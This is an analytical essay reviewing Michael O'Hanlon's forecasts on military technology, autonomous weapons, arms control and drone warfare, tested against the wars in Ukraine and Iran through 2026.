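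The Strategy Bridge's *Choosing Interests While You Sleep* (2020), by the Army officer Andy Forney, adds that the stakes in these places may be small for Washington but are existential for some of its allies. A strategy that does not promise to retake lost ground could make those allies doubt the whole alliance. Forney also questioned O'Hanlon's main evidence for sanctions, the measures against Russia after it seized Crimea in 2014, which O'Hanlon counted as a success because Ukraine stayed independent. Two years after the review, Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine. The 2014 sanctions were mild compared with what O'Hanlon proposed, but his best example of economic punishment now looks like a failure of deterrence.

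### Resolute restraint

In *The Art of War in an Age of Peace*, O'Hanlon (2021) widened this into a strategy for American foreign policy, which he called resolute restraint. He argued that the United States should defend its existing allies firmly but be slow to take on new commitments or use force. Responsible Statecraft (2021) contrasted the book with the views of "restrainers", who think American power has done much of the damage and want a smaller military role abroad. O'Hanlon shares their caution about new wars but wants to keep American alliances and overseas troops.

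In *A grand strategy of resolute restraint*, his summary of the book, he was very skeptical of admitting Ukraine and Georgia to NATO. He wanted to hold the defense budget roughly steady after inflation, when hawks were asking for growth of 3 to 5 percent a year. In a confrontation with China or Russia, he wanted the United States to avoid "drawing first blood."

That last rule could conflict with his plan for Taiwan. If China's submarines sank merchant ships, China would have used lethal force first, and attacks on Chinese shipping would be retaliation. But a blockade could begin with inspections, warnings and missiles fired into empty water, much like China's exercises in August 2022, in which case the United States would be the first to sink a ship.

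The book treats digital technology as one danger among several, and O'Hanlon's summary, which lists China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Afghanistan, climate change and pandemics, does not mention AI. He supports the strategy mainly with history, calling the outbreak of the two world wars and the absence of a third the three most important data points in modern security. The United States was disengaged before both wars and has kept alliances and troops abroad during the long peace since. Three cases are too few to be the main support for a strategy, particularly since nuclear weapons arrived at the same time as the alliances and O'Hanlon himself has credited those weapons with deterring major war.

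The book's title soon looked out of date, since Russia launched the largest invasion since the Second World War, as Saum noted in *Michael E. O'Hanlon Has Counseled 'Resolute Restraint' in an Age of Peace*. It is less clear that the invasion counts against the book's argument. Russia attacked a country outside NATO and left the members alone, which fits O'Hanlon's claim that firm alliances deter, though someone who wanted Ukraine in NATO could cite the same fact against it. *Managing the Risks of US-China War* (O'Hanlon, Sisson and Talmadge, September 2022) applied a similar mixture of firmness and caution to Taiwan, calling for a strategy that would deter China while making clear how to prevent nuclear escalation.

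### Autonomous weapons and human control

In the 2018 forecast, O'Hanlon called machines that decide when to fire a "highly fraught" subject with serious risks, and asked for careful ethical and legal oversight. But he expected armed forces to use them anyway for their speed, and thought limits would be hard to negotiate because Russia and perhaps others would probably object. In his essay on AI in future warfare, he added that the United States would also have powerful reasons to build such weapons, and that a ban would be hard to verify.

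Verification is a real problem because whether a drone waits for human approval can depend on a few lines of software. An inspector could count drones but could not tell from the outside which ones need permission to fire, and a government could change that with a software update after the inspector left.

O'Hanlon set out the limits he does support with Lori Robinson, a retired Air Force general. Robinson and O'Hanlon, in *The evolution of artificial intelligence and future of national security*, seem to have written early in 2020, since they mention the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani alongside Osama bin Laden as a target of such a manhunt, and American forces killed Soleimani that January. They made three proposals:

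- Armed forces should limit where and when weapons driven by AI or other complex algorithms can use lethal force, for example to the area around a ship, a military airfield or the Korean border zone.
- It "may also be smart" to ban machines from deciding when to kill people, such as robots that hunt a terrorist through a large city by facial recognition.
- Countries should probably ban the use of AI to attack a major nuclear power's command systems, because a government that feared losing its weapons might launch them first.

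Robinson and O'Hanlon wanted to calm the debate by separating AI from autonomy. In their account, an AI system produces its own algorithm from data, while a cruise missile follows a script that people wrote in advance. They argued that the world has had "autonomous killing machines" for a generation: cruise missiles since the 1970s, and by the 1990s the know-how for small "skeet" munitions that search a battlefield for warm objects such as tanks. The skeet is a good example, but the usual definition of an autonomous weapon excludes the cruise missile because a person chooses its target before launch. The threshold they thought armed forces had already crossed is therefore narrower than they implied.

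Their second proposal is also imprecise, because a machine's decision to destroy a tank is also a decision to kill its crew. They presumably meant weapons that pick out individual people, which would put them close to the campaigners for a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has called for binding rules since 2021, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict where, and for how long, others may operate. The two sides disagree less about which limits are good than about whether governments can agree on them and would keep them.

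Treaty supporters can also use O'Hanlon's argument about speed to make their case. Paul Scharre, whose book O'Hanlon cites on the incentives to build autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that machines reacting to one another could start a "flash war," much as trading programs have caused sudden stock market crashes. Nobody outside a battle can halt it the way a stock exchange can halt trading. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), by Kanaka Rajan and colleagues, warns of unplanned escalation, poor reliability in unfamiliar conditions and weaker human oversight, and argues that these also harm the armed forces using the weapons. If so, each side has a selfish reason to accept limits, provided the other does.

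They can also point out that a treaty may work without the great powers. An international convention bans cluster munitions, a category that includes the American weapon in O'Hanlon's own essay that carries skeet munitions. The United States never joined the convention, yet the last American company making cluster bombs gave them up in 2016, according to a newspaper article cited in Brookings' footnotes. The treaty may have been only one of several causes, but an unverified ban can evidently coincide with real restraint even when the main military power rejects it. The example is weaker evidence that a treaty would restrain the production of cheap drones, which hundreds of companies can make.

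### What happened in Geneva

Events have so far supported O'Hanlon's forecast about negotiations. On November 21, 2026, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The agreement followed 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts now have two years to write a text, and the governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

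O'Hanlon was right about the difficulty and about Russia. His 2018 forecast was less perceptive about Washington, because the phrase "whatever the United States may prefer" suggested that other countries would be the obstacle. His essay on future warfare came closer. Outside Geneva, the United States and China declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain, as Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reported.

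His larger prediction, that arms control will not prevent countries from building these weapons, has not yet been proved right or wrong. A nonbinding text would not contradict it. The United States, Russia or China would cast serious doubt on it by accepting binding rules before 2040 and giving up weapons because of them.

Narrower agreements have done better. Breaking Defense (2025) says Washington and Beijing already have an understanding that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons, and suggests that they still need to work out how to implement and verify it. In May 2026 their leaders also agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University. The nuclear understanding resembles the third proposal by Robinson and O'Hanlon but covers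 different behavior, because the two countries have promised to keep AI from launching their own weapons but not to keep it away from each other's command systems.

### The expectation of easy victory

O'Hanlon's most general warning about AI is that it could make leaders expect a quick victory. In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, which he wrote sometime after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, he argued that wars often begin when an aggressor comes to believe it can win quickly and fairly easily. That belief often rests on a new technology that the aggressor thinks it has mastered first. AI could be especially tempting because it speeds up combat and attacks on command systems, so a leader might hope to eliminate the enemy's leadership in one blow. O'Hanlon concluded that a partial lead in AI will not make victory quick or predictable.

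The argument holds only if leaders expected a quick win and a new technology encouraged them. His cases meet the first condition better than the second.

Germany in 1914 had excellent railroads, a strong arms industry and the Schlieffen Plan, which called for a fast defeat of France before turning on Russia. But railroads were decades old, and Germany's enemies had them too. Historians also give other explanations for the war. Forney's review of *The Senkaku Paradox* draws on Christopher Clark, who described leaders making decisions that locked Europe into a rigid system without seeing where it led. German leaders also feared that Russia would soon be too strong to fight, which is nearly the opposite of confidence in a new weapon.

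Iraq in 2003 fits much better. The Bush administration hoped that precision weapons would make the war a "cakewalk," but a long conflict followed. The technology did roughly what its supporters had promised, since American forces overthrew Saddam Hussein within weeks. They misjudged the occupation, where guided bombs were of little help.

O'Hanlon suggests that Vladimir Putin expected the 2022 invasion of Ukraine to repeat 2014, when troops without insignia took Crimea quickly and boldly. He does not name a technology in this case. His explanation amounts to overconfidence from an earlier success, which also partly explains another of his cases, Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union after the fast defeat of France.

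Nearly all of these cases are wars that started with confidence and went badly, and in that sense O'Hanlon chose them to fit his argument. Few leaders start a war of choice expecting it to last for years, so a list of long wars will contain many disappointed aggressors, whatever caused the wars. A fair test would include leaders who had a new weapon and held back, as the United States did when it alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. It would also include new methods that brought quick victories, such as Germany's in France in 1940 and the American-led coalition's in 1991. O'Hanlon grants that rapid victories sometimes happen, but he doesn't estimate how often, so his history cannot show that new technology makes war more likely.

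His practical advice to leaders considering war still holds despite this, because it depends only on the weaker claim that confident predictions have often failed, which the cases do show. The Taiwan calculations also support the advice without relying on history, since an optimistic general could predict victory by picking favorable assumptions. Brookings' *But can the United States defend Taiwan* argues that planners on either side could develop a plausible theory of victory, but that anyone confident of knowing the winner in advance would have a great deal to prove.

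This warning that quick victories rarely happen is harder to reconcile with what O'Hanlon says about American computers. If a first strike could disable US command networks for long enough for China to take Taiwan, a Chinese leader who expected a quick victory would be right. O'Hanlon calls for resilience so that such an expectation would be wrong. Until the Pentagon has done that work, the warning is a weak deterrent, and secrecy makes it hard for either government to know how much of the work is complete.

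AI might also change the estimates that leaders receive, a possibility O'Hanlon's essay leaves out. In *War and peace in the age of AI*, Sticher expects decision-makers to benefit from AI in the end, despite its use in spreading disinformation. Better analysis could expose a bad war plan before anyone acts on it. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) examine the prospect of AI systems becoming involved in decisions about whether to fight. If those systems learn from war games and peacetime exercises, they will have little data on how two modern powers would perform against each other, a question O'Hanlon thinks nobody can answer.

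## The forecast tested by the wars in Ukraine and Iran, 2022–2026

O'Hanlon's second forecast was three and a half years old when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. That spring, after Russian columns had stalled on the roads to Kyiv, he told The Washington Times (2022) that modern "kill chains," the steps from spotting a target to hitting it, made armored vehicles and convoys very vulnerable, especially where positions were "fixed and/or foreseeable." That qualification later became central to his view of drones. He advised armies to disrupt the enemy's command networks, use paved roads less unless infantry could protect them, and win control of the air early.

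A year later O'Hanlon was less impressed by the new technology. In The Washington Times (2023), he said the war in Ukraine looked more like World War I than "a futuristic vision of combat," because artillery and trenches still dominated it. The evidence at the time mostly supported him. At Brookings' *Terminator on the Battlefield* (2022), a panel O'Hanlon introduced, the analyst Samuel Bendett said people controlled nearly all the drones remotely and used them mainly for reconnaissance and directing artillery fire.

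The comparison went out of date within months. First-person-view (FPV) drones are small and cheap, and a pilot steers them through an onboard camera, often to crash into a target. A CNAS article (2025) dates their impact to the summer of 2023, when a Ukrainian drone commander told its writers that the new weapon had begun to change the conflict.

By August 2026 O'Hanlon thought that drones had "revolutionized the close fight," meaning ground combat near the front line. He explained this on Defense & Aerospace Report's *Defense & Aerospace Daily Podcast* (2026), in an episode on the lessons of Ukraine and Iran for ground forces. The defense writer Robbin Laird summarized the interview in *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* (2026). He mixes O'Hanlon's claims with his own theories of "kill webs" and an "impact force," but the two are fairly easy to separate. According to Laird, O'Hanlon said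 that mass-produced drones had replaced artillery, that almost nobody could move unseen along the 600-mile front, and that tanks had lost much of their role there.

O'Hanlon attributed much of this to the static front. He therefore expected the lesson to apply well to Korea, where two armies have fortified a predictable line for decades, and less well to a war of movement in the Baltics or a naval war over Taiwan. American Rheinmetall, which sponsored the episode, makes armored vehicles and benefits from the view that drones have not made them obsolete. But O'Hanlon had made nearly the same point about fixed positions in May 2022, so the sponsorship is unlikely to explain it.

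### Whether the front had to be static

O'Hanlon's caveat rests on the premise that a defender can concentrate drones only where it expects an attack. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. Spread evenly along the front, that would be 15 per mile, though some strike targets far behind it. An army that did not know where the enemy would attack could not cover every approach so densely.

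Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defense minister, suggests in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that the causation also runs the other way. He argues that drones are a large part of the reason armies can no longer maneuver. When troops gather for an attack, drones find and hit them before they reach the enemy. Russian forces have mostly given up large formations and advance in groups of a few soldiers.

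The order of events supports O'Hanlon's account of how the stalemate began. The lines had mostly frozen by May 2023, shortly before FPV drones became important, so those drones cannot have caused the stalemate. They may well be prolonging it, however, which matters for his Baltic scenario. Ukraine was also a war of movement in early 2022, and it became static within a year. In the Baltic scenario, NATO might need a deployment on the scale of the 1991 Gulf War to drive the Russians out, and assembling it would give them time to dig in and bring up drones.

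O'Hanlon has a partial answer. In the podcast he described a NATO counterattack around the Russian flank, through allied or even Ukrainian territory, with both sides jamming each other's electronics. That would avoid the densest defenses near the front, but not necessarily what Zagorodnyuk calls mid-strike drones, which attack supply depots, command posts and reserves some 30 to 300 kilometers behind the line.

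A recent exercise also suggests that drone crews can do well without a long-static front. In April and May 2026, about 3,500 American soldiers, most of them from an armored brigade, faced an opponent reinforced by Ukrainians at Hohenfels in Germany. The Ukrainian operators excelled, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?*. The exercise is good evidence that American troops were unprepared, but a training ground is small and a defender there has few approaches to watch, so it is weaker evidence about a fast-moving war across three countries.

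### Ships, satellites and submarines

In a war over Taiwan, O'Hanlon's caveat depends more on distance. If American ships stay far enough offshore, short-range drones cannot find them, and China must rely on satellites and long-range aircraft. O'Hanlon would jam satellite signals to the ground and confuse China with decoys and false radio emissions. He still considers submarines "one of our great aces in the hole" because the oceans are not becoming transparent, and he doesn't expect quantum computing to change that soon.

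The argument about satellites works better for ships than for bases. Because a ship moves, an old image of it is of little use and a decoy might pass for it, whereas China can record an airfield's position years before a war. The 2026 war with Iran showed this difference. According to Laird, O'Hanlon said that Iran had used surveillance with Russian help to make precise strikes on America's Gulf partners. Talmadge and Karlin (2026) conclude in *The end of the American way of war?* that the war undermined the belief that forward bases and surface ships are safe from attack.

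Distance may also protect ships less than it used to. Dickinson (2026), in *Ukraine is now a drone superpower*, reports that Ukrainian naval drones recently sank a Russian warship in the Mediterranean, far from the front. One sinking is weak evidence of how drones would fare against an alert fleet with air cover. But it means that important drone attacks are no longer confined to static fronts, and it fits O'Hanlon's 2018 picture of robots threatening shipping better than it fits his 2026 caveat.

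### Revolution or evolution

Zagorodnyuk goes further than O'Hanlon, arguing that the changes in Ukraine amount to a true revolution in military affairs (RMA). His test is whether new technology makes established doctrine unreliable. In the RMA that American planners pursued after 1991, small numbers of expensive, precise weapons were supposed to replace large forces. Ukraine now has precise weapons in large numbers. It made and used a reported 4 million drones in 2025, most of them small FPV drones, and its drone units cause more than 80 percent of enemy casualties with 20 percent of the personnel.

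He also argues that air superiority no longer means what Western armies assume. A force can control the altitudes where jets fly and still be unable to stop drones a few hundred meters above the ground. Jets may therefore no longer be able to make it safe for tanks and supply trucks to move.

Skeptics dispute how well the drones work. In *What Military Revolution?*, Thomas Greenwood, a retired Marine colonel, cites a study by RUSI, a British defense institute, which found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets in 2024. He blames jamming, weather, terrain and operator error, and adds that neither side has used drones to break through and win. An essay published by the Modern War Institute at West Point traces remotely controlled drones to a British test in 1917 and calls some predictions about the end of the tank "wild."

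The failure rate matters less because drones are cheap. If 80 percent of them fail, an army needs five for each one that arrives. O'Hanlon priced a short-range quadcopter at hundreds of dollars in 2018, so five might cost a few thousand, which is still low for a guided weapon. Greenwood also writes that the drones that did arrive failed to destroy the armored vehicles they targeted, but the equally skeptical West Point essay credits Ukraine with remarkable success against tanks.

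Ukraine's shortage of artillery shells also complicates the casualty figure, because it raises the drones' share of casualties even if they kill no more people than before. The figure shows how much Ukraine depends on drones, but not how well an army with plenty of shells and aircraft would do without them. Production figures vary too. The Hoover essay puts output at 10 million drones a year, but 9,000 a day comes to only 3.3 million, which is much closer to Zagorodnyuk's number. Hoover's larger figure may be factory capacity.

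Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Greenwood thinks an RMA must give one side a large advantage over its adversary, and Russia and Ukraine copy each other too quickly for that. This standard is too strict, because Japan and the United States both had aircraft carriers in 1941, and hardly anyone denies that carriers revolutionized naval war. A change can make old methods obsolete for both sides and still leave the two sides in a stalemate.

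Other analysts have become more convinced of drones' importance as the war has gone on. In a 2024 CNAS article, Stacie Pettyjohn concluded that drones had changed tactics without fundamentally altering the character of war, but a 2025 CNAS article described "a monumental transformation." By June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* credited new drones with undoing recent Russian gains, though this still falls short of the decisive breakthrough Greenwood looks for.

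O'Hanlon's position between these camps is reasonable. He accepts the revolution where the evidence is strongest, and his caveat resembles one made by the British strategist Lawrence Freedman, whom Greenwood cites. His views on equipment are consistent with this position. Laird reports that O'Hanlon is comfortable with the Army's plans to upgrade the M1 tank and develop a new fighting vehicle, the XM30, but supports replacing crewed aircraft with drones for reconnaissance. The weakness in his position is that he treats a static front as a condition planners can identify in advance, when drones may help to produce it.

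### Thirty-nine days over Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and the fighting stopped on April 8. According to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes, or about 330 a day. Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Its attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, hit several radars and killed seven American service members. In June the Iranian government was still in power and still controlled the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally passes.

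O'Hanlon had warned about this kind of result on the third day. *After the strike* (O'Hanlon and Talmadge, 2026) reviewed earlier air campaigns and concluded that overthrowing the government would be "very difficult and slow." In Kosovo in 1999, NATO needed roughly ten times as many aircraft as planned and bombed for ten times as long. Air power helped topple governments in Afghanistan and Libya, but capable allies were fighting on the ground. Iran's internal opposition was much weaker than Libya's. The forecast was good because it identified the campaign's lack of a capable ally on the ground.

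Mahnken (2026) recalls in *The American Military's Coming Marathon* that President Trump had expected the war to take "four to five weeks." The bombing lasted five and a half weeks, so he was nearly right about its length. But he was wrong about what it would achieve, which matters more for O'Hanlon's argument about the expectation of easy victory.

O'Hanlon had worried that AI might tempt a leader to try to eliminate an enemy's leadership in one blow. The first attacks on Iran killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials, yet the government survived. Joshua Rovner, in the same collection of Brookings essays, notes that Trump credited "Highly Sophisticated Tracking Systems" with finding them. That phrase could cover AI, satellites or human spies, so the strike is better evidence about the limits of precise surveillance than about AI in particular. But the attackers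 found and killed Iran's leaders on the first day and still did not get the political result they wanted, so better targeting software would probably not have changed the outcome.

In Brookings' podcast *Has the US lost the Iran war?*, recorded in May 2026, O'Hanlon himself connected the war to his history, comparing Trump's optimism to Germany's Schlieffen Plan and to American hopes for Iraq in 2003. He thought a successful American raid in Venezuela had made Trump even more confident than war planners usually are. This fits O'Hanlon's cases of leaders misled by an earlier success, but it gives less support to the claim that new technology encourages war.

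His colleague Robert Kagan argued in the podcast that the United States had already lost, because Iran would keep control of the strait. O'Hanlon called this a "plausible worst case." He agreed that the war had done more harm than good but thought a negotiated deal and, eventually, new pipelines might limit the damage.

He also estimated how many troops it would take to reopen the strait by force. A brigade of several thousand soldiers can typically control about 25 kilometers of front, and the United States might have to hold 50 to 100 miles of Iranian coast. That would require three to six brigades, or "low tens of thousands" of troops including support. He thought the operation was doable but risked hundreds or more American casualties and a long deployment.

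The arithmetic is sound for speedboats and for troops who must protect themselves, but not for long-range drones. Iran's Shaheds can fly hundreds of kilometers, so Iran could launch them from far behind any strip of coast American troops held. Kagan observed that "the occasional drone is all it takes" to threaten shipping. O'Hanlon did say that holding the coast would be only one of several requirements, and the others could easily be harder to meet.

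Breaking Defense called the Shahed Iran's main weapon of disruption and described it as slow, low-flying, easy to shoot down and priced at tens of thousands of dollars. Defenders often use much more expensive missiles against it. O'Hanlon worries most about this problem in Ukraine, where interceptors are running out as Russia fires more ballistic missiles. He is less worried about Taiwan. By Laird's account, he doubts that China's leader would start a war between nuclear powers just because the United States had used up half its Patriot interceptors, and he thinks American forces have enough anti-ship missiles to sink China's amphibious fleet several times over.

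In *The Senkaku Paradox*, O'Hanlon proposed responding to small attacks mainly with economic pressure, and the war also produced evidence about that approach. After air power failed to open the strait, the U.S. Navy blockaded Iran's oil exports. In May O'Hanlon said the blockade gave Washington leverage because it was shutting down Iran's economy. Breaking Defense reported in July that intelligence analysts expected Iran to hold out for at least 90 to 120 days, while high oil prices hurt the United States and its partners. China has a far larger economy than Iran and more ways to retaliate. If a blockade works slowly against Iran, a government planning one against China should expect a long and expensive contest.

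### The 2018 forecast after seven years

O'Hanlon's forecast runs to 2040, and almost seven of its twenty years have passed. He put robotics and AI in his group of fastest-moving technologies, and he expected cyberattacks to be a serious danger to forces that depend on data. The wars in Ukraine and Iran are an interim test of these predictions.

| Field | What he foresaw | What he missed | What is still open |
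|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | Cheap drones in large numbers, attacks on airfields | How much human pilots would achieve with very simple drones | Coordinated swarms, wars of movement |
| AI | Software that combines data from many sensors | The use of AI on language | Weapons that choose their own targets |
| Cyber | Dependence on data links as a weakness | How little cyberattacks would affect the early war in Ukraine | A paralyzing first blow against American forces |

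O'Hanlon's forecast was most clearly right about robotics. In his Baltic scenario, Russian quadcopters destroy jets on NATO airfields. Greenwood reports that Ukraine did something similar to Russia in June 2025, attacking air bases some 2,500 miles from the front. Robotics probably already counts as "revolutionary" on O'Hanlon's scale, because armies can now use huge numbers of guided weapons to hunt individual soldiers.

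But O'Hanlon expected swarms to produce this effect, whereas most drones in Ukraine have a human pilot and many are "deliberately simple," in Zagorodnyuk's words. He was right that robotics would be important, but partly for the wrong reason. Readers who had prepared for his "hyperwar" of fast autonomous machines would have been surprised by a slow war fought with millions of cheap drones.

His forecast for AI is harder to judge. He suggested in 2018 that software could combine data from many small satellites. Ukraine's Delta system now merges reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and soldiers into one picture of the battlefield, which can cut the time between finding a target and firing at it to minutes or even seconds. Delta also relies on good networks and on people who report what they see, so AI accounts for only part of that speed.

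O'Hanlon's examples of AI involved image recognition, and his survey barely covered language. At the Brookings panel in 2022, the analyst Margarita Konaev said the American company Primer had reportedly used AI to transcribe and translate Russian radio messages, many of them unencrypted. She thought AI had the greatest potential in processing battlefield information, though neither army was yet using it this way at scale.

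Autonomous weapons remain the largest open question. Zagorodnyuk wrote in April 2026 that fully autonomous weapons were still immature and often fell short of expectations, although investment in them was unprecedented. Ukraine has been giving its drones more autonomy, mainly so that jamming cannot stop them. O'Hanlon had emphasized the speed of combat as the reason for autonomy, but he anticipated the effect of jamming in his Baltic scenario, where underwater robots that lost contact had to continue alone. If jamming is the main reason for autonomy, armies may adopt autonomous weapons even in a slow war.

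The cyber forecast has the weakest support so far. Russia had strong reason to paralyze Ukraine's networks when it invaded, yet The Washington Times judged in May 2023 that weather had shaped the war far more than cyberattacks. O'Hanlon was mainly concerned with American forces, which rely more heavily on data, so this does not refute him. His broader point about dependence has more support. In February 2026 Ukraine restricted Russia's use of Starlink, a commercial satellite network that Russia had been using to steer long-range drones.

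### Why armies adopt slowly

Almost all of the change in Ukraine relied on technology that O'Hanlon could have seen in 2018, such as cheap quadcopters, small cameras and explosives. Soldiers, volunteers and small firms combined them, and O'Hanlon had called this kind of combination the hardest part of military change to forecast. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article on the Army, similarly argues that success in war depends less on who invents a technology than on who adopts it well. He credits Ukraine with updating its drone software every six weeks.

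Western armies are poorly organized for this. They usually write requirements, invite bids, develop a system, test it and then buy it. Zagorodnyuk considers that process too slow for a war like Ukraine's. American contractors often control the software and maintenance data for what they sell, so units cannot modify their own equipment. This is probably a greater obstacle for AI than for drones, because software that recognizes targets needs retraining whenever the enemy changes its vehicles or camouflage. Konaev also pointed out that companies and governments have reasons to exaggerate what their AI can do, which makes it hard for a buyer to know what works.

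According to Greenwood's history, the United States used about as many laser-guided weapons in a 1972 bombing campaign against North Vietnam as in the 1991 Gulf War, but with far less effect. If AI weapons also take nearly two decades to improve, those that exist today may not show their full value until close to the end of O'Hanlon's forecast period.

In January 2026 the U.S. Army assigned an airborne battalion of about 600 soldiers in Germany to master drones and ground robots, in an attempt to learn from the war in Ukraine. The unit was a project of General Randy George, the Army's top officer, whom Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed in April. In August his acting successor, General Christopher LaNeve, ordered the battalion to return to ordinary infantry duty after one last exercise. According to DroneXL (2026), O'Hanlon told The Wall Street Journal that George had begun to understand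 how thoroughly the war had changed close combat and that any setback to that work would be "deeply regretful and dangerous."

In LaNeve's defense, the battalion was an experiment, it will report its findings, and the Pentagon is still spending $1.1 billion on more than 300,000 small attack drones. Horowitz thinks the decision may reflect a new general's wish to make his mark, or a shift of forces away from Europe, more than a loss of interest in drones. O'Hanlon did not claim to know LaNeve's reasons either, but he worried that "vendettas" among the Pentagon's civilian leaders had spread to the officers. His criticism is persuasive even if LaNeve meant well, because the Army named no other unit to continue the work. Andreasen (2026), in *"We Fight Differently" Is Not a Plan*, warns against assuming that American forces will never have to fight as Ukraine does, an assumption that could make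 the decision seem harmless.

If anything, O'Hanlon's caveat about static fronts makes the decision look worse, because he thinks the lessons of Ukraine apply best in Korea, where the United States has troops and a treaty to defend the South. In September, lawmakers of both parties asked the Army for the data and analysis behind the change, according to Fortune (2026). O'Hanlon would loosen Congress's detailed control over spending on drones and munitions, which change every few years, but keep full oversight of slower and larger programs such as the Golden Dome missile shield. That could speed up purchases, but it would not have preserved the battalion's mission, which a general ended by order.
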